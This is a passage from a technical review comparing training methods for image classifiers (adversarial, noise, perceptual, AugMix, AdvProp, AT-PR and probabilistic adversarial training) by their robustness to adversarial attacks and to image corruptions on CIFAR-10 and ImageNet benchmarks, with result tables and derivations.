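Zhang and colleagues report a gap between training and test images of 11.40 points for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 at radius 0.03, and 4.83 points for uniform-noise training. These gaps seem to cover all images. The adversarially trained model's test score is 99.63%, so its gap could be at most 0.37 points if it used the same measure as that score. Over all images, the model's accuracy is about 84% on test images and 95% on training images, which matches the reported gap. Adversarial training therefore fits the training images closely, but loses some of that accuracy on new images.

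Adversarial training also takes more computation. On Zhang and colleagues' hardware, training ResNet-18 for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took three seconds with uniform noise and 30 seconds with adversarial training. The word "free" fairly describes the added stability under noise for someone who has already decided to use adversarial training, but it would mislead someone who only needs accuracy on noisy images.

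#### Random noise is not a corruption benchmark

Probabilistic robustness also covers much less than corruption robustness. Uniform noise of radius 0.03 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of about 1.0, while the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C moves it 2.19. At radius 0.12 the distance is about 3.8, within the range of the benchmark's noise corruptions, but the perturbation is still independent random noise. It doesn't resemble the smooth patterns of fog or the loss of contrast that adversarially trained networks handled very badly.

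### Pretrained networks and other kinds of augmentation

The networks that do best on corruption benchmarks usually do so because of large-scale pretraining or training on images edited in varied ways, which may include adding Gaussian noise. Their robustness could in principle differ in kind from that of a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images.

Zhang and colleagues tested five pretrained vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism found in language models. The largest, ViT-L, has 307 million weights, about 26 times as many as ResNet-18. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, ViT-L is far more stable under noise than the ordinarily trained ResNet-18. Its estimated accuracy over all images at radius 0.12 is 87%, which is higher than the adversarially trained ResNet-18's and about the same as its own after adversarial training.

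AutoAttack nevertheless reduces all five transformers, including ViT-L, to 0% accuracy after either ordinary or uniform-noise training. Adversarial training raises ViT-L's accuracy under attack to 43.05%, slightly below ResNet-18's 46.34%. Pretraining and size thus greatly improved accuracy on random noise without producing any adversarial robustness at the usual radius. The test used noise, not natural corruptions, but it is a reason not to take a high corruption score, such as DINOv3's on ImageNet-C, as evidence that a network would withstand attacks.

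AugMix, a training method that mixes several chains of image edits, is harder to judge because Rusak and colleagues did not test it against attacks. They found that it reached 48.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Without the noise corruptions it reached 50.4%, better than the 47.1% and 47.7% of their two noise-trained networks. Their own best network, trained with both locally patterned learned noise and photographs in altered artistic styles, reached 52.6% overall and 50.6% without the noise corruptions, but they did not attack it either.

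AugMix's gain comes from changes quite unlike pixel noise. One of them reduces the number of colour levels, which makes an image look similar to a JPEG-compressed one. This may help a network recognise compressed photographs without protecting it against the many other ways an attacker can alter the pixels. I expect the network's accuracy to be close to zero against attacks of radius 4/255, but the ImageNet-C results can't confirm that.

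 The missing test is a simple one: AutoAttack on the finished network.

### Why the transfer is stronger in one direction

Within a single norm ball, part of the asymmetry follows logically, because an image that withstands every perturbation also withstands random ones. But this argument applies only to images that withstand every attack. AutoAttack found errors on about 45% of the images that the adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified correctly when clean. On those images, according to Zhang and colleagues' figures, the network was still correct about 99.2% of the time under random perturbations of radius 0.03. Adversarial training had evidently made errors rare in the ball even where it hadn't removed them.

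Noise training does so little in return because, as shown earlier for Gaussian noise, weak noise almost never crosses a flat boundary that an attack crosses easily. Uniform noise of radius 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 for each colour value. If the boundary is at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image, then

probability of crossing the boundary ≈ Φ(−0.1/0.018) ≈ 1 in 60 million

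Training on this noise will almost never produce an error to correct, so it does little to move the boundary further away. An attack within the same ball can change all 3,072 values in the most harmful direction at once. If the direction toward the boundary is spread over the pixels like Gaussian noise, the attack moves the image about 1.4 toward the boundary, which is 14 times the distance needed to reach it.

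Stronger noise would reach more distant boundaries, but it would need a standard deviation of about 0.45 on a colour scale from 0 to 1 to cross a boundary at distance 1.4 even once in a thousand tries, and that would obscure most CIFAR-10 pictures. For the Euclidean ball of radius 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.16 is enough to cross a boundary at the ball's edge at the same rate, and randomized smoothing can certify the result of a vote among predictions on noisy copies of an image.

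The evidence for the asymmetry is therefore strongest for ℓ∞ attacks at the usual radius and for networks that classify without a vote. Even there, an ordinary network and a noise-trained one could both score 0% and still differ at smaller radii, as with the ten-point gain that Rusak and colleagues found at 0.001. Measuring accuracy at several radii between 0.001 and 4/255 would show where that gain disappears. Whether adversarial training helps against corruption is also uncertain, because it reliably makes predictions stable under small random noise, but the networks that Rusak and colleagues tested were less accurate on ImageNet-C after it.

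## Can one training method provide both kinds of robustness?

Several methods improve both kinds of robustness over ordinary training, but the settings that most improve one kind usually lose much of the other. In the shared formula, most of these methods change the distance that limits a perturbation, the transformation T that the attacker controls, or the summary A. AdvProp keeps the norm ball and changes the network instead.

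### Perceptual adversarial training

Shifting a picture by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it can move the picture a long way in Euclidean distance. A norm ball large enough to include such shifts would also include changes that ruin the picture. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore replaced the norm ball with all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. To compute this distance, they run both pictures through a network and rescale the activations at each position in each layer to length one. They then divide each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions and join everything into one long vector φ(x):

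distance between x and x′ = length of φ(x) − φ(x′)

This version omits the weights fitted to human judgements but still matches perception well. The researchers showed people an original and an attacked picture for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at several strengths, the average distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference.

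Training then minimises the largest loss within distance ε. The search is harder than ordinary PGD because a neural network defines the allowed set, so there is no simple formula for moving a picture back into it. Laidlaw and colleagues instead maximise

attack loss − λ × (amount by which the distance exceeds ε)

The second term is zero when the image is within the distance limit. For testing, the attack tries several values of λ, then moves the image back within the limit. For training, it raises λ on a fixed schedule and does not move the image back, so some training images end up slightly outside the limit. The distance can be computed with a separate network, such as AlexNet, or with the network being trained.

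Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against four attacks: AutoAttack in two different norm balls, an attack that shifts parts of the image, and one that changes its colours. The last column gives the share of images that each network classifies correctly under all four.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Euclidean, 1 | Shifting | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
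| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Euclidean attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| The worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

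Perceptual adversarial training doesn't train on any of the four attacks, but it did slightly better against all of them together than training on all four, and it took a quarter of the time. Its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack is about 19 points below that of a network trained for that attack. It also falls far short of robustness to every change that people can't see. A strong perceptual attack reduced the accuracy of the two networks trained this way to 2.1% and 9.8%.

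The corruption results are less encouraging. Laidlaw and colleagues report that perceptual training gives a lower relative mCE than norm-ball training. But Kireev and colleagues point out that relative mCE measures only how much accuracy a network loses to corruption, so a network that always gives the same label would get a perfect score of zero. When they measured plain accuracy on ImageNet-100-C, a network trained by Laidlaw and colleagues scored 45.2%, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary network with a smaller architecture. The perceptually trained network was more accurate at the highest severity, but its clean accuracy was only 71.5%, against 86.6% for the ordinary network.

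The radius explains part of this, as it did for norm balls. Kireev and colleagues retrained the method on CIFAR-10 with a much smaller radius, chosen for robustness to corruption, and reached 93.4% accuracy on clean images and 80.6% on CIFAR-10-C. The CIFAR-10-C result is better than that of ordinary training (74.6%) but worse than that of training on Euclidean attacks of length 0.1 (83.4%).

### A faster relaxation

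Kireev and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the computation. Suppose that φ is the first part of the network and h is the rest, so that the network's output is h(φ(x)). If the distance uses only the activations φ(x), without rescaling, the search is to

maximise loss(h(φ(x + δ))), with the length of φ(x + δ) − φ(x) at most ε

Let v be the change in the activations, φ(x + δ) − φ(x). The same search then becomes

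maximise loss(h(φ(x) + v)), with the length of v at most ε

on the condition that some picture x + δ actually produces the change v. Kireev and colleagues drop this condition. What remains is an ordinary search in a Euclidean ball, but among activations instead of pixels. The largest loss can't be lower than before, since every change that was allowed still is. Some new changes are impossible for any picture. For example, a layer that ends in ReLU units never outputs a negative number, but the relaxed search can make one negative.

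The full method perturbs the input, the output of the first layer and the outputs of later blocks, with a separate size limit for each. One backward pass gives the gradients for all of them, and each perturbation is a step along its gradient of the maximum permitted size. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for perceptual adversarial training and 1.3 hours for norm-ball training.

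Training on one-step attacks at large radii can leave a network defenceless, so Kireev and colleagues tested their single-step relaxed method against the perceptual attack of Laidlaw and colleagues and against 100 steps of one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. The relaxed method gave more robustness to the perceptual attack than either Euclidean training or full perceptual training, when each used its best settings for corruption. All three gave much more robustness to Euclidean attacks than ordinary training did. The relaxed method therefore improves both kinds of robustness, but because the researchers chose its radius for corruption, we shouldn't expect it to match a network trained for attacks at the usual radius of 0.5.

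On CIFAR-10-C the relaxed method reached 84.1% accuracy, 0.7 points more than Euclidean training. The whole gain comes from glass blur and the three kinds of noise, where average accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.7%. On the other eleven corruptions, the relaxed method averaged 84.3% and Euclidean training 84.4%. Training with a distance closer to human perception therefore didn't make the network more accurate on images with fog or low contrast.

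The gains from relaxed perceptual training partly add to those from image editing. The table shows accuracy on corrupted images with and without this training. The consistency term penalises a network for giving different predictions on differently edited copies of one image.

| Other training method | CIFAR-10-C, without | CIFAR-10-C, with | ImageNet-100-C, without | ImageNet-100-C, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
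| None | 74.6% | 84.1% | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepAugment | 85.3% | 87.8% | not reported | not reported |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 88.5% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| AugMix and consistency term | 88.6% | 89.6% | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| Photographs in artistic styles | not reported | not reported | 53.7% | 54.3% |
| Learned noise | not reported | not reported | 57.7% | 58.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the benefit shrinks from 9.5 points to 1.0 as the other method gets better, which suggests that the methods mostly correct the same errors. On ImageNet-100, however, the benefit is larger with AugMix than without it. Kireev and colleagues ran their attacks only on networks without these additions, so we don't know how robust the combined networks are to adversarial attack.

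### Adversarially chosen image transformations

An attacker can also change how the picture is processed. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, start with a trained network c that takes a picture and returns a picture, for example one built for compression or for sharpening small images. With its normal weights φ, it keeps the picture's content. With slightly altered weights, it shifts the colours or leaves artefacts. The attacker chooses the alteration δ, so in the shared formula

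T(x, δ) = c(x), computed with weights φ + δ

The limit applies to each layer separately, so with the paper's setting of 0.015, no layer's weight vector can change by more than 1.5% of its length. PGD then searches over the weights of c for the change that most raises the classifier's loss, and the classifier trains on the resulting image. A separate check reduces any change that alters the image's structure too much.

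DeepAugment is similar but distorts the weights and activations with hand-designed operations instead of a search. Comparing the two methods is therefore close to comparing an average with a maximum over similar, though not identical, sets of distortions.

Calian and colleagues prove that idealised versions of both methods reach zero error on the test corruptions as the amount of data grows. The proof is for two classes and assumes that a perfect classifier is among those the method can learn. It also assumes that the training transformations leave the correct label unchanged and cover the test corruptions, meaning that any group of corruptions that can occur in the test has a probability above zero in training. Under these assumptions, one classifier is right on essentially every allowed transformation, so it minimises both average and worst-case error. The theory therefore gives no reason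 to prefer either method when data is unlimited. The coverage assumption is doubtful for fog, because a compression network with altered weights is not guaranteed to produce a picture that looks foggy.

On CIFAR-10-C, the method combined with earlier ones had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 7.83%, compared with 8.11% for DeepAugment, 10.90% for AugMix and 23.51% for perceptual adversarial training. Researchers usually report mCE on this dataset as a plain average error rate because it has no standard AlexNet baseline. If these figures follow that convention, the combined method's accuracy was 92.2%, close to the best score on RobustBench, and perceptual adversarial training's was 76.5%, close to that of an ordinary network.

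The improvement over DeepAugment is only 0.28 points, so searching for harmful transformations adds little on this benchmark. The search should matter more under attack, and Calian and colleagues report significantly better results than AugMix and DeepAugment against perturbations in both ℓ∞ and Euclidean balls. But those two methods do badly under attack, so beating them is a much weaker result than matching adversarial training in the same ball.

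### AdvProp and its separate layers

AdvProp, the 2020 method described earlier, trains on clean and attacked images together but gives each kind its own batch normalisation layers. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the average activation over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. If clean and attacked images have different average activations, a shared layer normalises both with a combined average that matches neither.

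Kireev and colleagues doubt that the extra layers are worth having, since AdvProp barely beats plain ℓ∞ training on average under corruption and can take up to 50% longer to train. The average hides a large difference between corruptions, though:

| Training | Clean | Average under corruption | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
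| Euclidean attacks, radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| Relaxed perceptual | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.0% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| AdvProp | 94.7% | 82.9% | 77.0% | 88.2% | 68.6% |

AdvProp almost removes the loss in fog and reduces the loss at low contrast, but it protects less against noise. It may be the better choice for a camera often used in fog, despite its lower average. These figures don't prove that the separate layers are responsible, because the comparison is with Euclidean training and AdvProp also uses clean images.

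Kireev and colleagues did not test the AdvProp network against adversarial attacks. Its adversarial robustness is hard to guess from the training method, because the normalisation layers it uses at test time processed only clean images during training.

### AT-PR

AT-PR, the hybrid method in PRBench, changes which attack the network learns from. Several PRBench researchers had introduced it earlier in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, it runs PGD from several starting points, explores the boundary around the errors it finds, and trains on the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors.

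Suppose a norm ball contains two regions of errors, a narrow one that fills a millionth of the ball and a wide one that fills 1% of it. If the loss is highest in the narrow region, PGD may well end there. Correcting the errors in that region would make the network robust to one particular attack, but would reduce the error rate under random perturbations by only 0.0001 percentage points. AT-PR targets the wide region, and correcting the errors there would reduce that rate by one percentage point.

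PRBench presents AT-PR as combining the advantages of adversarial training with those of training on random perturbations, but as slower to train. But in the later *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), AT-PR was less accurate than PGD training on clean images and under attack, and about as accurate under random perturbations. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop AT-PR.

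### Probabilistic adversarial training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir propose a method of their own that gives extreme perturbations less weight. (Researchers abbreviate both probabilistic and perceptual adversarial training to PAT, but the two methods are unrelated.) It starts from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The paper states the bound through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One of them is random noise around the image, and the other concentrates on pictures with a high loss. The proof shows that the bound comes down to something simpler:

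probability of an error under noise ≤ (average loss under noise) ÷ (smallest loss that any error has)

By Markov's inequality, a low average loss under noise limits how often the network can make errors. The loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When the network makes an error, some wrong label has at least the same probability as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most one half and the loss is at least 0.69. If the average loss under noise is 0.07, the network therefore misclassifies at most about 10% of noisy copies.

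The way to improve this bound is to lower the average loss under noise, which is what noise training does. The link with attacks comes from the sampling. The method draws perturbations with a probability proportional to

(probability under noise) × e^(c × loss)

which favours harmful ones. It then multiplies each perturbation's influence on the weights by e^(−c × loss), which cancels the preference. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that with enough perturbations per image, the result is the same gradient as in noise training. In its ideal form, the method is therefore noise training by a different route.

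The version they train in practice is much closer to adversarial training. It uses one perturbation per image, and at c = 0.42 the full correction would leave the hardest images with very little influence on training. An attacked image with a loss of 6 would have 12% of the influence of one with a loss of 1. They replace c in the correction with 0.001, which raises that figure to 99.5%. If the sampling were exact, this version would minimise the log-sum-exp form from the section on the shared formula, with t at about 0.42 and the images slightly reweighted, so it would lie between the average and the worst case.

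But the sampling is far from exact. With the paper's settings, the noise in the theory has a standard deviation of about 1.3 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, which would destroy any picture. The program adds noise of only 0.001 in each of 100 gradient steps and pulls the picture back towards the original. It behaves like a gradient attack with a penalty on distance, so the theorems describe the trained networks only loosely.

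The table below shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean logit pairing is adversarial training with an added penalty on the label scores. As in PRBench, the noise columns leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise, so the last column multiplies by clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean | PGD | C&W | Noise, 0.1 | Noise, 0.2 | Noise, 0.2, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
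| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% | 15% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 44.94% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 63% |
| Clean logit pairing | 83.23% | 44.11% | 43.34% | 95.37% | 78.77% | 66% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 39.23% | 95.25% | 78.22% | 63% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.44% | 32.53% | 30.51% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 66% |

The probabilistic method is about three points more accurate than PGD training under the strongest noise but 14 points less accurate under the C&W attack. Clean logit pairing has almost the same accuracy as the probabilistic method under that noise and keeps nearly all of PGD training's adversarial robustness. The probabilistic method would be a reasonable choice only for someone who cares a lot about strong random noise and little about attacks, and they could also consider noise training, which the paper doesn't include in its comparison.

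Unlike the network trained with conditional value at risk in PRBench, this one has similar accuracy under PGD and C&W, so its remaining adversarial robustness is probably real. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir did not test on any corruption benchmark or run AutoAttack, which might lower the accuracy figures further.

They credit part of the gain under noise to the reduced weight on extreme perturbations. On CIFAR-100 with a wider network, adding the weights raised accuracy under the strongest noise from 63.98% to 67.12%. With ResNet-18 it made almost no difference (59.83% and 59.78%). A three-point gain is surprising, because the weights of two images differ by less than 1% unless their losses are more than ten apart. The paper gives one figure per setting, without repeated runs, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

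### Clean accuracy, computation and unfamiliar images

Clean accuracy depends mostly on how strong an attack the network is trained to withstand. The relaxed perceptual method, at a radius chosen for corruption, lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10. Full perceptual training, at a radius chosen for attacks, lowers it by between 12 and 23 points. The published scores come from different networks, so they don't show that a single network can combine the small loss of the first method with the adversarial robustness of the second.

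Training now takes less computation for small radii, but not for large ones. On ImageNet-100, the relaxed method took 6.2 hours on one GPU. Laidlaw and colleagues needed 120 hours on four GPUs for full perceptual training, although they used a larger network and different hardware. Probabilistic adversarial training takes about seven minutes per pass through CIFAR-10 on a 2025 GPU, or almost 12 hours for all 100 passes.

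None of these methods reliably prepares a network for changes unlike those in training. Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 networks on three further collections of images. Relaxed perceptual training changed accuracy from 5.9% to 6.3% on natural photographs chosen for their difficulty, from 33.2% to 33.1% on pictures of artworks such as paintings and sculptures, and from 16.6% to 17.7% on photographs redrawn in artistic styles. Training on redrawn photographs raised accuracy on the last collection to 62.5%, but only to 6.5% on the difficult natural photographs.
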